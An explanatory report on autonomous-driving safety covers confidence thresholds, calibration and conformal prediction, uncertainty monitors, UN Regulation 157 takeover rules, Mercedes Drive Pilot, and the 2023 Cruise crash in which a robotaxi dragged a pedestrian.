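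IEEE 2846 requires companies to consider how hard the car ahead might brake, but lets them choose the figure. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose and check such values. If the robotaxi company assumed that the van would never brake harder than 6 m/s², the robotaxi's safe distance would fall from 40 to 32 metres. The robotaxi could follow more closely and merge more easily, and the proof would be just as valid. To justify the 6 m/s² figure in its safety case, the company would need measurements of how hard the drivers around its cars brake.

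## Setting a confidence threshold: calibration, cost and conformal prediction

RSS limits how close a car may get to others, but it does not predict whether the driver approaching a dark junction will give way. The robotaxi at that junction went ahead only if its confidence score was above 0.95, an illustrative figure. A company can derive a real threshold from the cost of its mistakes, provided its software's scores are accurate probabilities.

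### When asking is worth the delay

Suppose the robotaxi can either go or ask a remote assistant. If it goes, it is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong move costs *W* on average, counting the many cases in which the other driver brakes in time. If it asks, the delay costs *D*, and the assistant gives a wrong answer with probability *q*, which again costs *W*. Going costs *pW* on average and asking costs *D* + *qW*, so asking pays only when

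*p* − *q* > *D*/*W*

If the assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and a wrong move is as bad as 10,000 delays, then *q* is 0.001 and *D*/*W* is 0.0001. The car should ask only when *p* is above 0.0011, which means its confidence is below 99.89%.

By this calculation, 0.95 is a very low threshold. Even with an assistant who is never wrong, it makes sense only if a wrong crossing is about 20 times as bad as a delay. But a threshold near 0.999 would stop the car very often. In the invented counts for the dark signal, a threshold of 0.99 made the car wait at a third of the safe crossings.

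Most of the 0.0011 threshold comes from the assistant's mistakes. Halving the delay would lower it only to 0.00105, while halving the assistant's error rate would lower it to 0.0006. Greater accuracy would therefore make many more requests worthwhile than greater speed would.

Statisticians call the version without human error Chow's rule. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats it as the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right. With the figures above, Chow's rule would have a car ask for help at a *p* of 0.0005, even though the assistant would be twice as likely to be wrong as the car. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds that account for both the cost of human review and the reviewer's error rate, but for decisions outside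 driving.

The cost of asking also changes from moment to moment. When a power cut darkens the signals in a whole district, many cars ask at once and each waits longer for an answer. If *D* rises a hundredfold, the threshold rises to 0.011, so a car that used to ask when its chance of error was one in 900 should now go alone unless the chance is above one in 90. That looks reckless, but the calculation compares only asking and going alone. The car could also park, which needs no assistant, though the cost of parking depends on where the car can stop. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies by situation. If a company uses one threshold for a whole city, its cars will ask too often on some streets and too rarely on others.

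### Why a score of 0.99 may not mean 99%

A neural network's last step turns raw numbers into positive scores that add up to one. These scores look like probabilities, but that step doesn't compare them with how often the network is right. Training also pushes the score of the correct answer towards one, and in a large network this can continue long after the network has learned to classify its training examples correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration, how closely the scores match the actual frequency of correct answers, got worse even as classification errors fell.

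The usual measure is expected calibration error. Engineers sort predictions into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Average score in bin | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 94% | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 75% | 0.10 |
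| 0.60 | 100 | 55% | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.06.

A low average calibration error can hide a serious error at the top of the scale, where a driving threshold lies. Suppose the software is right only 99% of the time when its score is 0.9999, and is perfectly calibrated everywhere else. Its expected calibration error is at most 1%. But its real chance of error at that score is also 1%, about nine times the 0.0011 at which the car should ask for help. The car goes ahead because the score implies an error chance of only 0.01%. To check the scores near such a threshold, at 1.1 mistakes per 1,000 predictions, the company needs about 9,000 predictions there to see ten mistakes.

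The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw numbers by a constant, which they choose using data that the network did not train on. If the raw number for "safe to cross" is 4 higher than the one for "unsafe", the score is 0.98. Dividing both by 2 halves the difference and lowers the score to 0.88. Temperature scaling does not affect accuracy (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). In a choice between two options, it also leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged, so it cannot help the software tell a safe crossing from a dangerous one. It does give the company a number it can use in the cost rule.

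The scores do not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the true probability lies on. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A correction fitted on one kind of data may fail on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier research in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated when the data differed from the training data. The company that tested its traffic-light software only in summer could have corrected its scores perfectly for summer and still not know how often a score of 0.99 is correct when snow covers the lens. Methods may also fail to transfer between tasks: *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested 3D object detectors on driving data and found that training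 methods designed to calibrate 2D detectors struggled to improve them.

### A bound from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether scores are probabilities. It turns the past errors of any predictor into a limit on its next error. Suppose a robotaxi predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The engineers then do the following:

1. Set aside *n* recorded pedestrians that the predictor did not train on.
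2. Measure the distance between each pedestrian's predicted and actual position.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate, α, and take the distance at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction, and plan a path that stays outside it.

With 99 pedestrians and an α of 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the next pedestrian will be within 1.2 metres of the predicted position with at least 95% probability.

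This is because the new pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. The result holds for any predictor, though a bad one produces a wider circle.

The 95% is an average over all the situations the data represent. If 90% of the pedestrians were out in daytime, the circle could contain 97.8% of them and only 70% of those out at night, and the guarantee would still hold.

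Guaranteeing that failures are very rare takes a lot of data. The rank cannot be higher than *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. For an α of 0.05, 19 pedestrians are enough. For one failure in a million, the company needs 999,999, and the radius is then the largest error among them, so one unusual event or faulty recording could determine it. With fewer pedestrians, the radius is infinite and no path counts as clear.

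Consecutive video frames of the same person are nearly identical, so they do not count as separate examples. A million frames from 1,000 crossings count as closer to 1,000 examples than a million. Waymo has the same difficulty when it tries to show a low death rate by counting miles.

### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. Four pedestrians with random starting points, destinations and speeds crossed a junction while a car drove through it. The researchers collected 2,600 sets of pedestrian paths and used 1,000 to train a neural network to predict movement, 1,500 to calculate the circles and 100 for testing. Every half-second, the car planned a five-second route that kept a set distance from every circle.

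The car was meant to keep the required distance for the whole run in at least 95% of runs. A pedestrian can leave the circle around their predicted position at any step, so the permitted 5% failure rate was divided among 30 steps, about 0.17% each. The circle's radius at each step was the second-largest prediction error among 1,500 examples. The car kept the required distance in 99 of 100 test runs.

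This is encouraging, but it does not fully test the theory. Each run lasted 60 steps, but the researchers used only 30 in the calculation because they had too little data. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each look-ahead time, and let the planner relax the distance rule when no path satisfied it. They did not run another planner in CARLA for comparison or report how long the car waited. Waiting matters because circles that are too large can merge and leave no path, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

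*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) compared planners in simulations of two vehicles meeting at a four-way junction. A planner that flagged any collision risk above 1% had no collisions in 100 runs, while a rival method that also allowed for uncertainty crashed in 10% of its runs. No collisions in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, so the test was too small to show that the planner kept the risk below 1%.

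### When the car changes what people do

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Independent examples from the same source satisfy it. Lindemann and colleagues also had to assume that the car's movements do not affect the pedestrians, which they consider roughly true when the car drives conservatively.

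Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* why the assumption can fail. A pedestrian may step out in front of a slow car but hesitate when the same car accelerates, so data from the slow car do not represent the fast one. The size of the circle affects how the car drives, which changes how pedestrians behave, and the errors in predicting them determine the size of the circle.

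Their solution is to start with a circle wide enough to be safe, perhaps 2 metres, and record how pedestrians behave around the car. The engineers recalculate the circle and add a margin for how much the next change in driving could alter the pedestrians' behaviour. They repeat this each time the driving changes. To calculate the margin, they need an upper limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car. They can set this limit in a simulation but would struggle to establish it for a real street. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly, until the circle stops changing. Its guarantee depends on assumptions under which the circle settles.

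A robotaxi company cannot collect calibration data for a software release that drives differently until that release is on the road, so each such release needs either a generous margin or a safety driver for its first miles.

### Night, rain and unfamiliar scenes

Weather can also break exchangeability. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used a conformal method to set the confidence threshold of an off-the-shelf camera detector, trained on general photographs, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A separate threshold for night brought the miss rate back to 20% or less, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

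No car could brake for that many false alarms. A robotaxi would do much better than this detector because it also has lidar and radar and compares successive images. The experiment still shows that adjusting a threshold can reduce misses but cannot recover what the camera failed to capture. The car must also detect which conditions it is in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

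Taylor and colleagues propose first choosing how many false alarms, λ, a company would accept to avoid one missed object. The software should then keep any detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 1% when λ is 99. This applies the cost rule to detecting objects instead of deciding how to move, and it explains why a car should take a possible pedestrian seriously at 1% but trust that a road is clear only at 99% or more. The method also needs calibrated probabilities, and the researchers have not finished testing it.

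Some systems are designed to recognise unfamiliar scenes directly. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. When rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, the estimates immediately got worse and the aircraft left the runway every time.

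One system adds a detector that raises an alarm when images look unlike the training data, and uses conformal prediction to set the alarm's threshold. It also plans every movement so that a safe fallback remains possible without the network. This planning is needed because a drone that can always land is still unsafe if it is over a busy road when the alarm sounds.

The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the alarm then sounds so often that the vehicle gets little done. The engineers also need calibration examples from the unfamiliar conditions. A company can collect these before it takes its cars to a rainier city, but it can't collect them for events nobody has thought of.

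After an alarm, the vehicle needs another way to perceive its surroundings. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) switches from neural-network perception to a program that detects objects from their geometry. Such a program may fail to identify an object but can still detect that something is in the way.

### Does braking when in doubt help?

A car could also brake whenever its own network's output is uncertain. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested this on 160 simulated routes, half with familiar situations and half with unfamiliar versions of them. The driving network, SparseDriveV2, scored many candidate paths, and a monitor measured its uncertainty from how evenly it spread its scores over the best 32 and how narrowly the first beat the second. When this measure stayed above about 0.923 for three updates in a row, the monitor requested gentle braking, then a stop if the uncertainty continued. *AutoAgent0*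 set the threshold on 40 other routes.

The table shows the share of routes that the car completed without a collision, a timeout or another serious fault.

| System | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| With uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| With RSS monitor | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| With detector of unfamiliar scenes (adapted from AESOP) | 52.5% | 45.0% |
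| With AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% |

The uncertainty monitor made the car less successful on both kinds of route. On the familiar routes, the driving score, which gives partial credit, still rose from 70.3 to 74.5, which would fit a car that crashed less but stopped too much. The monitor also missed real danger. In one encounter, the network's uncertainty did not last for three updates, and the car hit a pedestrian. Uber's one-second wait had the same weakness, since it also delayed the response until a warning had persisted.

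These results probably make AutoAgent0 look better than it is, because its developers built or adapted the monitors they compared it with. Each system drove each route only once. A monitor's braking request also took effect only if it scored better than the network's plan on a measure that included progress, so some requests had no effect. A monitor whose requests always took effect might have prevented more crashes, but it would probably have caused more stops.

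AutoAgent0 checks each planned path against a separate estimate of the scene. If no path passes, an AI model that interprets images chooses another manoeuvre, such as steering around the obstacle or reversing, and the car carries it out only if it passes the same check. The model's median response time was 4.7 seconds. In a larger test, a version that simply braked when no path passed completed 74.0% of routes, with 0.05 collisions per route. The full version completed 83.4% but had 0.145 collisions per route, nearly three times as many.

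The researchers also tested six thresholds for the score a path needed to pass, using 34 routes. With the strictest threshold, no cars collided but 12 ran out of time. The threshold they adopted, 0.43, resulted in two collisions and two timeouts, and the loosest resulted in six collisions and four timeouts. A slightly stricter threshold of 0.45 resulted in five collisions, which suggests that 34 routes are too few to find the best threshold.

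Uncertainty may be a weak guide to danger. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments of a simulated driving test. Of these, 83 came during interactions with other road users, so the measure did pick out difficult situations. Seven involved a collision and nine more involved other unsafe driving, which leaves 84 moments when stopping the car might have achieved nothing. In 17 cases the paper found no apparent reason for the uncertainty. These counts don't show how many crashes happened when uncertainty was low.

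Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, argue for measuring the danger of the planned path instead, because a network may drive well in a strange scene and badly in an ordinary one. When the danger exceeds a threshold, their system hands control from the network to a planner that follows explicit traffic rules. For example, the car loses its right of way if an ambulance will reach the junction within ten seconds. In simulations of vehicles running red lights, including emergency vehicles, the system had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone. But the simulator gave the system the speed of everything around it and identified which vehicles were ambulances. On a real street the car would have to work that out itself, and if it failed to recognise an ambulance, it would underestimate the danger.

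### What companies disclose

It is not clear whether any robotaxi company has published the score at which its cars stop or ask for help. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash made Uber's emergency braking figures public. The information EU manufacturers give the regulator about requests to an operator might not become public.

A published threshold would mean little without calibration data. A car that goes ahead at 0.99 with accurate confidence scores may be safer than one that waits for 0.999 with inflated scores. Outsiders could learn more from how often the cars were wrong when they went ahead with a score just above the threshold, and how often they stopped with a score just below it when the road was clear.

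## UN Regulation 157: ten seconds to take over

Robotaxi companies keep their thresholds private, but UN Regulation 157 sets several for automated lane keeping systems. These Level 3 systems drive on motorways while the person in the driving seat looks at something else. The regulation dates from June 2020 and took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

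The first version limited these cars to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted their use to traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists the amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, which came into force in January 2023. A car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, so that it can reach a hard shoulder if there is one.

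### Switching on and staying awake

The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires the driver to switch the system on deliberately. The system may start only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be belted in and available to take over, the data recorder must be working, the system must have passed its self-check, and the weather and road must be suitable. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system normally has to issue a transition demand at once.

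The system judges whether the driver is available from signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, a warning starts. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

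If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, up to 30 seconds could pass before the system has to treat the driver as unavailable, followed by 15 seconds of warning and at least 10 seconds of transition demand. The car could travel about 2 km before it begins to stop. The system would still be steering, braking and monitoring the road throughout, so the delay is much less dangerous than in an ordinary car. The checks show that someone is awake in the seat, but not that the person knows anything about the traffic.

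### From the request to the stop

Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, which the system knows about in advance, from unplanned ones. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. The table shows the shortest possible sequence at 130 km/h, assuming the car keeps its speed until the tenth second.

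| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a stop | 524 m |

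The car therefore has to make its request at least half a kilometre before the exit. At 60 km/h, 200 metres would be enough.

During the minimal risk manoeuvre (which the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre"), the system must aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, to give the drivers behind more time to react. It may briefly brake harder to jolt the driver into responding. The car must stop where the risk is lowest, which may be in its own lane. The driver cannot use the system again until the car is restarted.

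An unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, triggers a takeover demand as soon as the system detects it. The driver may not get ten seconds, because at 130 km/h the car's sensors need a range of only 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. The system must be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help, which takes 130 of those metres at the braking rate the regulation assumes, 5 metres per second squared. The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and the hazard may be closer than that.

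After a severe failure the car may start its stop immediately. Manufacturers have to declare which failures count.

### When the car may resist its driver

If a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent it, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to the car's limit, and may swerve. This is required even if the manoeuvre can only make the crash less severe, a case in which Uber's software in Tempe would not carry one out.

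A driver can normally overrule the system by steering with enough force or by braking harder than it does. Either action also switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel. Braking with no hand on the wheel slows the car and triggers a transition demand, so braking alone does not leave the car with nobody steering. Once a demand is under way, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

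The introduction to the regulation states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, such as when a driver looks up at the alarm and jerks the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. But if the lorry is only a sensor error, the system may block the right manoeuvre. The data recorder must log every time the system reduces or suppresses a driver's input, so investigators can find out that it happened.

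### Is ten seconds enough?

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on how people take over from automated cars. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Ten seconds is well above the overall average, but the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang similarly noted that their own meta-analysis of 129 studies used group averages, so some individuals could have taken much longer. It also measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

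The measured takeover time also depends on when researchers stop timing. Some stop when the driver's hands return to the wheel, which Liang and colleagues think may be largely a reflex. They prefer the first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Even that does not prove that the driver has understood the situation, since a frightened person can steer hard in the wrong direction.

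*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two phases separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average, and at most 5.55, to react to the request by pressing a button. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average, and in one case 21.2, to regain control of the car. The two averages add up to about seven of the ten seconds. If the second phase has the usual skewed distribution, a rough calculation suggests that about one takeover in nine lasted longer than ten seconds. Visibility and the distance to the car ahead made no significant difference to the first phase, which fits the idea that this reaction is mostly reflex.

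Take-over time also depends on what drivers are doing beforehand. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Martens, Zhang and colleagues, found that people took longer when they were holding a device or doing something visual, and less time when the request came with a sound or vibration. Regulation 157 requires such a signal. It also requires the car to shut off entertainment on its own screens, but the car cannot shut off a phone in the driver's hand, which is the sort of distraction that slowed people down in the meta-analysis.

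People were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so a driver who has not had a takeover request for three months is likely to do worse than these averages. Drowsy drivers are even harder to predict. Liang and colleagues describe drowsiness as dulling the senses and slowing movement, and distinguish it from fatigue, which can come from watching a monotonous road. The checks on blinking and closed eyes may catch drowsiness, but a fatigued driver with open eyes would probably pass them.

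A longer warning would help some of these people. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers get more time than they need, but worse again when they get much more than they need, because they may treat an early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. Under Regulation 157, a manufacturer could do this only by adding to the ten seconds.

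The length of the ten-second takeover period matters less than it seems, because the car keeps driving throughout. The greater weakness is that the driver can end the period early. A driver who looks up, takes the wheel after two seconds and passes the attention check is in control immediately, perhaps five seconds before understanding what is happening.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to meet the regulation, in December 2021, and sold its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It worked at up to 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic. In December 2024 the German authorities approved it for 95 km/h, at which a driver could read while the car followed a lorry in the slow lane. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) gave a starting price of 5,950 euros on the S-Class and the EQS.

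UN vehicle regulations do not apply in the United States, so Mercedes sought permission from individual states. The California DMV (2023) called it the first company allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in that state. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year.

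In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated versions of both models, citing weak demand and high costs. Auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* adds that the system's old computers weren't powerful enough for speeds above 95 km/h. Heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW dropped its Level 3 option, a 6,000-euro extra limited to 60 km/h, from the 7 Series for similar reasons. Mercedes's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, also works in cities, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. Auto.cz expects German orders to open in the first half of 2027.

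Mercedes had promised to accept legal responsibility for crashes directly caused by a fault in Drive Pilot, but not where the driver had "failed to comply with their duty of care", as quoted in Thatcham Research's *COMMENT*. According to *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, that responsibility ends when the driver takes over after a request. A driver who takes over too soon therefore becomes liable earlier than necessary.

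Lawyers writing in Carrier Management (2022) called the promise "practically illusory" for American consumers. A company also cannot take over criminal responsibility by announcing it. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, argue that existing law does not settle cases such as an automated car running a red light and killing someone without having asked its driver to take over. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, but her job was to watch the road, whereas a Drive Pilot user is allowed to look away from it.

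### Watching all the time

Supervised systems such as MB.Drive Assist Pro come under a different rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024. It covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The driver stays responsible and must monitor the road at all times. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop.

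Regulation 157 lets the driver read and requires only a check that they are ready to respond, whereas Regulation 171 forbids reading, a ban that has to be enforced even though a better system makes it harder to keep paying attention. The introduction to Regulation 171 states that drivers are likely to supervise less as they come to trust the system, and that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere.

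Crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's supervised system, suggest that the difficulty is serious. In an investigation it closed in April 2024, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for the amount of driving it did. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the change had worked.

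These figures come from crash investigations, which over-represent drivers who stopped watching, so they cannot show how common inattention is. They do show that some drivers did not react to a hazard that was clearly visible through the windscreen for ten seconds, when nothing in the car prompted them to act.

Supervised systems may also ask for help very late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars whose automated steering reached its limits. The cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane, far too late for a driver who was not already watching.

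### A middle course, or a stage to skip

Supporters of Level 3 can argue that it divides the work sensibly. Until the driver takes over, the car must manage every situation on the roads where it operates, including failures, and if the driver does not respond, it must stop. Drivers do not have to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do poorly. They also get their time back, whereas a Level 2 driver who follows the rules gains only some relief from the work of driving.

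The argument for skipping the takeover request is that distracted drivers handle it badly. People who have been reading or watching a film lose track of the road, a condition that *When Context Dominates* (2026) and other research call being "out of the loop", and they respond more slowly and less effectively when they have to take over. If the car can stop itself safely whenever nobody responds, the argument goes, engineers might as well improve the stop and do without the request, because a driver taking over mainly adds confusion.

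Carmakers' reasons have been largely commercial. Fortune (2021) reported that executives were worried about product liability, because at Level 3 the responsibility for driving shifts to the vehicle. Audi had abandoned its plan for a Level 3 A8 in 2020. Lidar makes the cars expensive, and the feature is hard to sell because it works only in narrow conditions. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has said that the company was too early, and Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that it intends to go straight to Level 4, sometime after 2030. Auto.cz disputes this because Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, for which it has not given a date.

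The critics are right about the handover, but the cars replacing Drive Pilot still need one. Until Level 4 arrives, skipping Level 3 means selling more capable Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to notice problems themselves and may get no warning. On a motorway, a car that must keep driving safely for ten seconds after a takeover request is probably safer than one that relies on the driver's constant attention, even if its driver takes over badly. That advantage comes from the car's ability to drive and stop alone, which is why Regulation 157 allows such systems only on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The UN rules of 2026 also require cars with no driver to be able to drive and stop alone.

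## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

A driverless car has to determine for itself how to stop when something goes wrong. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

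The fullest public account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, drew on the same documents for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), and advises readers to assume that the documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

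### Two collisions

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street. After the light turned green, the woman began crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
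|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
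| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| About 5 | Remote staff connect to the car | Still moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed fault makes the software end the manoeuvre | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened without that driver, which is true but does not show whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

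Exponent found that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed a driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, and the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It also concluded that the software might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid her, since the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. By a rough calculation that takes the point of impact as fixed, the car would have stopped about 5 metres short of her if the software had taken a full second to respond to the first collision and then braked at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. The redacted pages may contain a reason why this was impossible.

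The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would obstruct the Cruise car. Braking whenever two other road users might collide would cause many needless stops, but braking after a car in the next lane has hit someone would cause very few.

Koopman also objects that the car had earlier sped up by 8 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and the extra speed left the car less time to deal with anything unexpected. As with the Waymo car in Santa Monica, a comparison of reaction times does not account for the car's speed before the emergency.

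### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, where other drivers can run into the car and it can block an ambulance. Cruise was also under pressure about blocked streets. In August 2023, after its cars had obstructed emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the company agreed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Koopman suggests that such criticism may have influenced the design, though he has no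 direct evidence.

The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid her from the lidar, except for one raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have done for a frontal impact.

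A second error, in Cruise's map, set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed there despite misjudging the impact.

The software's difficulty in recognising her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. Its collision response treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. So it responded as if the car had hit a person, but located that person incorrectly.

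Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise the car could have gone on looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified a person under the car.

### How sure should the software have been?

Suppose that *u* is the probability that someone is under the car and *s* the probability that another vehicle will hit it if it stays where it is. If moving with someone underneath does harm *M*, and being hit does harm *S*, the car should move only if

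*uM* < *sS*

A car that waits for a minute with its hazard lights on in a 25 mph street might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit by another vehicle hard enough to injure someone. If dragging a person is ten times as bad as such a collision, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in a million.

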